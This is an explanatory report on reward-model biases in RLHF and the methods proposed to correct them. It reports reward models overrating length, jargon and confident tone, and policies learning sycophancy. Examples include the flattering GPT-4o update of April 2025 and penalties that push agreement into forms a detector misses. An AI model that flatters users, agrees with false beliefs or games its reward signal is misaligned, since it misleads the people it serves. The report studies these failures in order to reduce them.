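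The researchers tested GR3 on two Qwen3 chat models, with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. They used two benchmarks that have a language model as judge, the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto without any correction for length.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
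| Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Training with GR3 raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew by only 7 tokens. Standard training doubled the average length and reached a lower score. Any bias toward long answers in the judge would have helped the standard policy, so it can't explain GR3's lead.

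Whether standard training appears to improve the smaller model depends on the benchmark. Training raised the model's Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 6.

These are the best results of any method described here, but the judges were language models, not people. The safeguard against overcorrection also relies on the reward model to identify good answers, so if the reward model overrates padding, the safeguard protects padded answers.

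Adapting the penalty to the prompt doesn't settle how heavily to penalize length. Suppose a group contains only two answers, A and B, with 200 and 400 tokens and rewards of 0.80 and 0.85. At the α used for mathematics, the adjusted rewards are 0.66 and 0.59, so A ranks higher. At the α used for chat, they are 0.799 and 0.848, so B ranks higher.

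## Can a reward model be made to ignore several biases at once?

If a developer corrects a reward model only for length, the model can still reward other spurious features, such as headings, jargon and flattery. These are harder to correct because software can easily count an answer's words but can't measure its vagueness as simply. The developer first has to find out which traits the reward model overvalues, and by how much.

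### Measuring one trait at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. These traits often occur together in ordinary preference data, so the researchers had GPT-4o produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of them. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any other effects of rewriting would appear in both.

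Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. Recruits from Prolific judged four of the traits, and the researchers judged vagueness, because those questions required knowledge of language-processing research. The researchers then calculated two measures for each reward model. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the answer with more of the trait. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's.

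A high skew isn't necessarily an error, since people may like lists too, so it is more useful to measure the gap between the model's skew and theirs. The model can still make errors when that gap is zero. If people and the reward model each choose the flattering answer in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skews match even though miscalibration is 100%.

The researchers averaged results over four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, trained on the same public collection of preference data. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often than people did. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, that is worse than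 the 49% expected if the models had chosen at random at the same overall rate.

The human verdicts are an unreliable standard for some traits. The study scored agreement as 1 when all three judges chose the same answer and two-thirds when only two did. Three judges flipping coins would average 75%, or slightly less if they could also call a tie, as these judges could. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so the majority verdicts on those traits may be little better than chance. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness, but the judges of that trait knew what the study was testing.

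### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Averaged across the five traits, having more of a trait correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

The raters behind the training data might have had different tastes, so the researchers examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer was a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation with raters' choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, so at least for these traits, some of the bias seems to come from exaggeration by the reward models.

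A reward model can easily exaggerate a rater bias because its scores are perfectly consistent, while raters' choices vary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18 points. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always scores higher, so the reward model and best-of-N would choose it every time, while raters would choose it in about 54% of such pairs.

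Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, showed that a reward model can learn a formatting bias from a small share of its training data. They started with about 71,600 comparisons and added false ones, in which two answers had identical text but the one in bold or in list form was labelled as better. The bold examples made up 0.7% of the training data and the lists 1.4%. A reward model trained in the ordinary way on this mixture preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%.

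### Adding comparisons in which the trait loses

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* corrects the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds comparisons that contradict the bias. The researchers find training comparisons in which neither answer shows the trait, have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and label the chosen answer as better than the rewritten one. They then train the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these new comparisons for each trait, adding some ordinary comparisons for lists and jargon.

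Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0, and adding jargon to the rejected answer raises its score by 1.5. The rewritten answer then scores 2.5, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 38%, and training makes a large adjustment. If jargon added 0.2, the probability would be 69% and the adjustment half as large. The correction therefore grows with the bias. It continues even after the bonus reaches zero, because the probability is then 73% and training can still reduce the loss by penalizing jargon.

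The table shows how the correction changed each measure, in percentage points.

| Trait | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for the change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

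Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The corrected models still disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the pairs, and the drop in miscalibration was statistically significant only for vagueness and jargon.

The researchers attribute the increases for lists and sycophancy to overcorrection. The original reward models favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so training against these traits moved the models further from people's choices. For sycophancy, this may not be a fault, because people chose the flattering answer about half the time, and this measure counts a reward model as miscalibrated if it favors flattery less than they do.

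These results come from training a separate version of each reward model for each trait. The researchers also trained a joint version against length, jargon and vagueness, with 500 counterexamples for each. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, nearly as much as with separate training, and the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%. The researchers did not train a policy with any of these reward models, so the study doesn't show whether the answers users see would improve.

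### Hiding the trait from the score

Counterexamples train the reward model to avoid a trait by using individual rewritten answers. Li and colleagues' method, DIR, instead changes the training objective so that the model's internal representation of two answers contains as little information as possible about which one has the trait.

DIR uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent. ODIN, the two-headed reward model for length, penalises correlation, which can miss some biases. For example, if a reward model prefers medium-length answers to both short and long ones, the correlation between score and length can be zero, but the mutual information would be above zero.

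For each comparison, let b record which answer has more of the trait, for example whether the chosen answer is the longer one. DIR aims to maximise

I(predicted choice; prompt and answers) − λ × I(predicted choice; b)

where I is mutual information and λ sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training already raises a lower bound on the first term. The second is too hard to calculate exactly, so Li and colleagues estimate an upper bound on it with a small classifier, in a loop:

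1. For a batch of comparisons, subtract the reward model's internal representation of the rejected answer from its representation of the chosen one.
2. Train the classifier to guess b from this difference.
3. Take the average log-probability that the classifier gives to each comparison's own label, and subtract the average it gives to labels drawn from the whole batch.
4. Adjust the reward model to predict raters' choices better while lowering the result of step 3.

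Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half of the comparisons. The result of step 3 is then about 1.10 if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and zero if that probability is 50%, which is no better than chance. The classifier keeps training because otherwise the reward model could learn to encode length in a form the classifier had not been trained to detect.

The method relies on the score depending only on the internal representation, so a trait that isn't encoded there can't affect the score. But the estimate is a reliable upper bound only if the classifier is good at detecting the traits that are encoded. A high λ can also overcorrect, because which answer is longer may partly indicate which is better.

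DIR reduced the length bias modestly. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and differences in style, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 after ordinary training and 0.468 after DIR. The ordinary model learned this bias even though the chosen answers in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, which is further evidence of exaggeration.

Li and colleagues also trained policies starting from Llama-3.1-8B. The policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. On a separate chat benchmark, it wrote answers of 679 tokens instead of 754. One trivia benchmark accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in the nine-benchmark average, and the average gain on the other eight is 0.9 points.

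### What planted biases can show

To test DIR on sycophancy, Li and colleagues introduced the bias into a public dataset by inserting "Yes, you are right." into answers in either 40% or 80% of the comparisons. They added the phrase to the chosen answer in 70% of these cases and to the rejected answer in the rest. For the test, they added it to the worse answer in each pair and measured how often the reward model still chose the better one.

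They also corrected for length and the planted phrase together, with a separate classifier for each.

| Share of data with the phrase | Training | RM-Bench accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy with the phrase added to worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ordinary | 67.3% | 0.481 | 82.6% |
| 40% | DIR, length only | 68.4% | 0.424 | not reported |
| 40% | DIR, phrase only | not reported | not reported | 88.6% |
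| 40% | DIR, both | 70.0% | 0.445 | 84.4% |
| 80% | Ordinary | 65.8% | 0.467 | 79.7% |
| 80% | DIR, length only | 68.5% | 0.408 | not reported |
| 80% | DIR, phrase only | not reported | not reported | 86.2% |
| 80% | DIR, both | 68.9% | 0.424 | 85.1% |

The joint correction improved on ordinary training by every measure, but each correction was less effective than it was alone. With the phrase in 40% of the data, the joint correction kept about 63% of the reduction in length correlation and only 30% of the gain in resistance to the phrase. With the phrase in 80% of the data, it kept 74% of the reduction and 83% of the gain. Overall accuracy was still highest with both corrections.

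In the test with a planted formatting bias, DIR reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 51.2% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points in one of RewardBench's four categories and rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in the other three.

A planted bias makes a clean experiment because the researchers know exactly where it is and can label every example. Real sycophancy is unlabeled and can appear as a softened correction, an omitted objection or a false statement that fits what the user believes. A classifier trained to detect one fixed sentence may miss all of these. The planted phrase also adds nothing to an answer, so removing its influence does no harm, whereas real agreement is often correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether DIR could find real sycophancy, or remove it without also removing deserved agreement.

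### Removing a direction from a finished model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, its activations, and its last layer turns these into a score. Fein and colleagues collect examples with and without a trait, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for the trait. They then change the activations h of every answer:

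corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the answer's activations lie along the trait's direction. When α is 1, the formula completely removes their component along that direction.

Suppose there are only two activations, the score is their sum, and the first one represents verbosity, so p = (1, 0). Answer A has activations (3, 4) and answer B has (1, 5), so A scores 7 and B scores 6. The correction changes A to (0, 4) and B to (0, 5), so B now scores higher. If a reward model penalises verbosity, the same formula removes the penalty. To correct for several traits, the researchers first adjust the traits' directions to be at right angles to each other, so that no overlap is removed twice, and then subtract the component along each one.

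They tested five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The length test used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer more than twice as long. A correct answer should not score lower than an incorrect one just because it is verbose. The table shows how often each type of correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one.

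| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not tell correct answers from wrong ones and preferred long answers. The four newer ones had the opposite bias and often preferred a wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this overcorrection to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Removing the verbosity direction closed most of the gap for three of the four. The improvement for Skywork's Llama model was too small to distinguish from chance.

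The direction of a length bias can also depend on the task. On RewardBench 2, which covers chat and safety as well as reasoning, the newer models' scores still rose with length. The correction learned from mathematics raised the AllenAI model's correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues see this as undoing the overcorrection, but a developer worried about padding in ordinary chat might see it as making the bias worse.

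### Confident wrong answers and the order of options

Fein and colleagues also compared answers worded as "The answer is..." with answers worded as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on four sets of questions. When both versions gave the same wrong answer, a good reward model should score the hedged version higher. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the model scored the confident version higher more than half the time. Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% of cases on mathematics. Hedging a correct answer reduced its chance of outscoring a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

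After the researchers removed the hedging direction, this penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for all five models. The correction did not simply turn a penalty for hedging into a reward for it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork's Llama model had scored the confident version of an answer higher almost every time. After the correction, it did so in 65.4% of cases where it had ranked the plain answers correctly and in 33.7% of cases where it had ranked them wrongly. The bias had been hiding information about how likely the model was to be wrong.

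Complete removal can also destroy such information. In a related test, the researchers labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured how closely the label each model preferred matched its accuracy. For Skywork's Qwen 8B model, setting α to 1 raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork's Llama model, the same setting reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while an α of 0.5 left it almost unchanged. The right α varies between models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

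All five reward models also favoured some positions in a list of options. This differs from a rater's preference for whichever answer appears first, because the options are part of the question and the reward model scores one answer at a time. On multiple-choice mathematics, the correction reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork's small Qwen model, the standard deviation fell only from 17.2 to 16.0.

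Removing the directions for length, position, hedging and stated confidence together reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any loss below five points, which is a generous margin. The reward models kept nearly all of their general accuracy, but the test did not measure whether each bias stayed corrected when the directions were removed together. Fein and colleagues separately retested the length correction under best-of-N.

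### Agreement and familiar style

Sycophancy was harder to correct with the same method. Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers the reward models had ranked correctly and added a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases.

Removing a direction for agreement usually made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. But in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it also made them less likely to follow a correct suggestion on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. On one set of varied reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork's Qwen 8B model followed wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and the rate for those correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, the AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

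The direction represents agreement, whether or not the user is right. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell agreement with a correct claim from agreement with a false one. They scored it by how often it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where guessing gives 50%. It scored between 49% and 77%, compared with 84% to 100% for telling verbose answers from concise ones. A penalty on agreement would have to make the same distinction to avoid discouraging agreement with correct claims.

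Fein and colleagues also found a bias towards the style of particular language models. They measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model, compared with its typical probability under nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models favoured answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this preference could reflect quality, if better answers resemble that model's writing.

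The researchers conclude that style is too closely tied to content for a simple linear correction, but they report no attempt to correct the reward for style, and their evidence is weaker than for sycophancy. A classifier detecting style from the activations scored 66% to 85%, and removing one direction lowered its score to near chance for four of the five models, much as it did for position.

### Separating hidden causes

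Causal-representation methods try to recover the hidden factors behind an answer and train the reward model only on those that should matter. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible under certain conditions.

When developers can name and measure the bias, the proof assumes that the text contains enough information to recover all the hidden factors, and that changing the measured trait noticeably changes the distribution of every spurious factor. The proof also defines the good factors as those independent of the trait, so correcting for length would also discard thoroughness.

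Ng and colleagues tested this version on planted biases, including one involving the phrase "Yes, you are right." As they varied how often the phrase accompanied correct answers, their method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. That is still low for a choice between two answers, and the language models they used were small and older.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the reward model's representation into two parts and calculate the score from only one, without requiring developers to name the bias. A second scorer tries to predict raters' choices from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever helps it succeed. They report better reward models and policies in mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. However, the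 method counts a factor as "causal" if it predicts raters' choices, so if raters consistently choose flattery, flattery can end up in the part that determines the score.

Ng and colleagues' second proof covers biases that nobody has named. It relies on differences between raters. If one rater responds to accuracy and length, and another to accuracy and jargon, the factor they share is accuracy. The proof assumes that each rater's score is a linear function of the factors that rater uses, that every rater uses all the good factors, and that no spurious factor influences every rater. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a spurious factor shared by every rater from a real reason to prefer an answer. They did not test this version on text.

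## Can a reward be corrected for sycophancy?

Fein and colleagues made reward models less sycophantic by removing a direction from their activations, but the models also agreed less often with users who were right. Developers could make a penalty more selective by applying it only to answers that endorse a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large such a penalty must be to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

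### How a gap in scores raises agreement

Under their rule for how traits spread, agreement with a false belief becomes more common when it correlates positively with exp(score / β), the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 and every correction 0, and β is 1. Training multiplies the 0.30 by e (about 2.718), which gives 0.815, and multiplies the 0.70 by 1. The new share of agreement is 0.815 / (0.815 + 0.70), or 53.8%, so the policy now agrees more often than it corrects the user. At β = 0.5, the share would be 76%.

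Best-of-N has a similar effect. If agreeing answers always score higher, the selected answer agrees whenever at least one of the N candidates does. With four candidates, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, also 76%.

### The smallest penalty that prevents the rise

To stop the increase, developers can subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with the false belief. Let p be the starting share of agreement, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of exp(score / β) among agreeing answers and corrections. The share after training is then

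p × M₁ × exp(−λ/β) / (p × M₁ × exp(−λ/β) + (1 − p) × M₀)

This equals p only if M₁ × exp(−λ/β) equals M₀. Solving for the penalty gives

λ = β × ln(M₁ / M₀)

If M₁ is no larger than M₀, agreement would not increase even without a penalty, so the right penalty is zero. In the example, M₁ is e and M₀ is 1, so λ is 1. The penalty lowers the agreeing answers' score from 1 to 0, and the policy still agrees 30% of the time after training.

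The penalty is harder to guess when answers vary in quality, as real ones do. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are plausible and raters prefer them to corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. If corrections score 0, the Bradley-Terry model gives the plausible answers about 0.41 and the absurd ones about −4.6. The average for agreement is slightly below zero, so a developer who compared averages would see no need for a penalty. But at β = 1, training would raise agreement from 30% to 36.7%, because it discards the absurd answers and promotes the plausible ones. A penalty of 0.30 on agreement would prevent this increase.

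Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy does. The penalty reduces the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one.

The guarantee only holds sycophancy at its earlier level, so a policy that was sycophantic 30% of the time before training is still sycophantic 30% of the time afterwards. A penalty of 2 in the first example would reduce the share to 13.6%, but would also move the policy further from the result of ordinary training. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing power, so the researchers derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average rate of agreement steady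 but lets the rate rise on some prompts and fall on others.

They did not test either version of the penalty experimentally. They think a developer who can reliably detect agreement can reduce sycophancy fairly easily. The harder question is whether the policy keeps the other benefits of training, which they leave to future work.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues did test the mechanism behind the penalty. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a set of prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct any mistake. Three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

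The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of them. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, cites this work as evidence that RLHF can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the preference data.

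Two features of the test make the 30% to 40% figure uncertain. The instructions to agree and to correct produced responses in different styles, so the reward models may have given higher scores for an encouraging tone rather than for agreement itself. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contained no false belief. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, and in one of the listed prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer.

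Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test whether the gap in scores predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score, then applied best-of-N to a different policy. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on those where correction scored higher, as the theory predicts. The same policy was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

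### An earlier penalty, tested on poems

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty in practice. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's activations, to tell sycophantic answers from others. They then subtracted its output from the reward:

corrected score = score − λ × sycophancy score

They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original score among 32 answers to the same prompt. The original score therefore still had more influence on which answer won.

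For the test, a language model commented on 300 poems three times each. The first prompt gave no opinion, the second said the user really liked the poem, and the third said the user really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each of the last two comments was more positive than the first. Papadatos and Freedman measured sycophancy as the percentage of comments that were more positive when the user liked the poem, minus the percentage that were more positive when the user disliked it. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about zero, and one that always followed it would score 100.

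As N rose towards 32, best-of-N made the comments more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the corrected one. This is evidence that a penalty can reverse the direction of the effect, but choosing among 32 candidates applies far less optimization pressure than full training, which the researchers did not attempt. They warn that probes can be brittle, and they left the trade-off with general performance for later work.

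Shapira and colleagues cite this result as support for their single penalty. The two methods are only loosely similar, because Papadatos and Freedman penalised answers to every prompt, whether or not the user was wrong, and set λ without calculating the value needed to prevent a rise in sycophancy.

### What a penalty needs to detect

Any penalty on agreement needs a reliable detector. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user. Shapira and colleagues also point out that neutrality is hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement. Training with the penalty then pushes the model toward the forms of agreement that the detector misses.

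In the first example, suppose the detector misses a quarter of the agreeing answers, which then keep their score of 1. With a penalty of 1 on the rest, agreement rises from 30% to 38%, and the missed answers grow from a quarter of all agreement to nearly half. At β = 0.5, agreement reaches 53%, and the missed answers make up about 71% of it. The penalty still helps, since agreement would have reached 76% without it, but the remaining sycophancy is harder to find.

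Second, the developer must know which user beliefs are false. Suppose a user is right, the starting policy agrees 70% of the time, and agreement again scores 1 point more than disagreement. At β = 1, ordinary training would raise the share of correct agreement to 86.4%. A 1-point penalty on all agreement would keep it at 70%, and the developer would lose that improvement.

Datasets of factual questions supply this knowledge because the answers are already known. In ordinary conversations, someone has to judge each claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a benchmark that labels each user claim for validity, stakes and openness so that a grader can separate appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting.

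A developer could try to avoid the problem by using the poem test, which compares answers to the same request with different user opinions, and penalising differences between the answers. This needs no correct verdict on the poem. But a model that gives the same wrong answer whatever the user believes would not be penalised. The method could also make a model less likely to change its answer when a user offers good evidence.

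Some apparent sycophancy is ignorance. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of apparent sycophancy failed for different reasons. A Llama model's failures came mostly from lacking the knowledge to answer, while a Qwen model's came mostly from deferring to the user despite having it. Penalizing agreement addresses the second failure but can't supply missing knowledge.

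### Raters who wrote the prompt

Developers could also try to reduce the bias before it reaches the reward model. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who holds a false belief may favour answers that share it. They call this arrangement author-coupled labelling and expect less bias from independent raters.

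Suppose raters who hold a certain false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters choose that answer 20% of the time. Users who state the belief in their prompts hold it, so if they rate the answers themselves, they choose the agreeing answer in 80% of comparisons. If independent raters judge the answers instead, and 40% of them hold the belief, they choose the agreeing answer in only 44%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer scores 1.39 points higher than the correcting answer in the first case and 0.24 points lower in the second. The benefit of using independent raters shrinks as the belief becomes more common among them, and disappears if they all hold it.

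Independent raters may still favour agreement because they prefer an answer that seems supportive or saves the user from embarrassment, even if they know the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues which found that people preferred answers matching the user's beliefs even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A direct test would give the same answers to the prompt's author and to independent raters, then train a reward model on each set of judgements. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from a Stanford study described in *Проучване*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. More than 1,000 volunteers discussed real or hypothetical situations with chatbots. They trusted the chatbots more when the chatbots approved of their behaviour, and said they would be more likely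 to ask them for advice again. This fits the conjecture, but no independent raters judged the same replies, so the study doesn't show whether the users' involvement made the difference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users rate answers to their own prompts when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI had used these ratings before the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

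In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how giving user ratings more weight could increase sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, and user ratings score the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the correction leads by 0.7 points. If the main signal has 60%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to increase sycophancy. OpenAI has called its explanation of the episode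 an early assessment, and it changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Results from its standard behavioural tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before deployment tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. That trial relied on user approval, as the new reward signal did, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users enjoy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

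OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would refine its training techniques and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. Neither statement reports a test of a corrected reward, so the recovery supports withdrawing a bad update but not any particular penalty.

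### Sycophancy in current models

Developers now report progress, though not a solution. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic says that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The newest Gemini model, however, misses the score that Google itself treats as a sign of good balance, according to БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a Bulgarian version of a November 2026 report by the German broadcaster BR.

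Independent tests do not show a clear decline in sycophancy across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave more considerations supporting the user's position than opposing it. The trend since 2024 was slightly upward, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.136). In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports on a Stanford study which found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but that sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse.

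These findings can differ because researchers measure different behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second how often it shares the user's opinion on a subjective question, and the third how often it protects the user's self-image too much. Only the first directly measures a change from a true answer to a false one, so a penalty that applies only to false beliefs could improve that score and leave the other two unchanged.

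*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work showing that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also reports a concern that researchers usually score sycophancy with an automated judge that nobody has checked against human perception. A judge that scores politeness as agreement would label a courteous correction sycophantic, and a developer who used it to detect sycophancy would train the policy to be rude.

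Sycophancy may be hardest to correct when the user doesn't hold a plainly false belief. The BR report also describes a test by researchers in Würzburg, who wrote 192 questions in which people justified their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour and asked whether they were right. Chatbots challenged the behaviour in about nine in ten cases, but some sided with the user in morally grey areas, such as telling a partner white lies to avoid an argument. The models were at least a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. A developer can't look up the correct answer to a question about white lies before deciding whether to penalise agreement.

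## Does correcting one bias make another worse?

A penalty on sycophancy leaves a reward model's other biases in place, and training still pushes the policy towards high scores. If flattery adds less to the score, the policy may rely more on length or a confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names this problem, reports a case of it in a small language model, and argues that the usual tests of a correction can't detect it. Researchers had already seen something similar in computer vision, where suppressing one misleading cue made image classifiers depend more on others.

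### How a correction can pass its test and still fail

A developer can fit a length correction on a fixed test set of prompts and answers by estimating how much the reward model's score rises with length when other measured features stay the same, then subtracting that amount. On the same test set, the corrected score no longer rises with length and depends on the other features as much as before. The subtraction guarantees both results, so they don't show that the correction succeeded.

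The policy's own answers may combine these features differently. If its long answers tend to hedge, a reward for length also rewards hedging. Removing that reward lets short, confident answers become more common, even though the reward model scores confidence no higher than before.

The effect of length on the score can also differ between the test set and the policy's answers. If scores rise with length among short answers but fall among very long ones, a linear correction fitted to the short answers would deduct points for length, while one fitted to the very long answers would add them. Lamparth and colleagues construct a mathematical example in which the policy's answers get better or worse depending only on which test set is used to fit the correction.

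### Five possible outcomes

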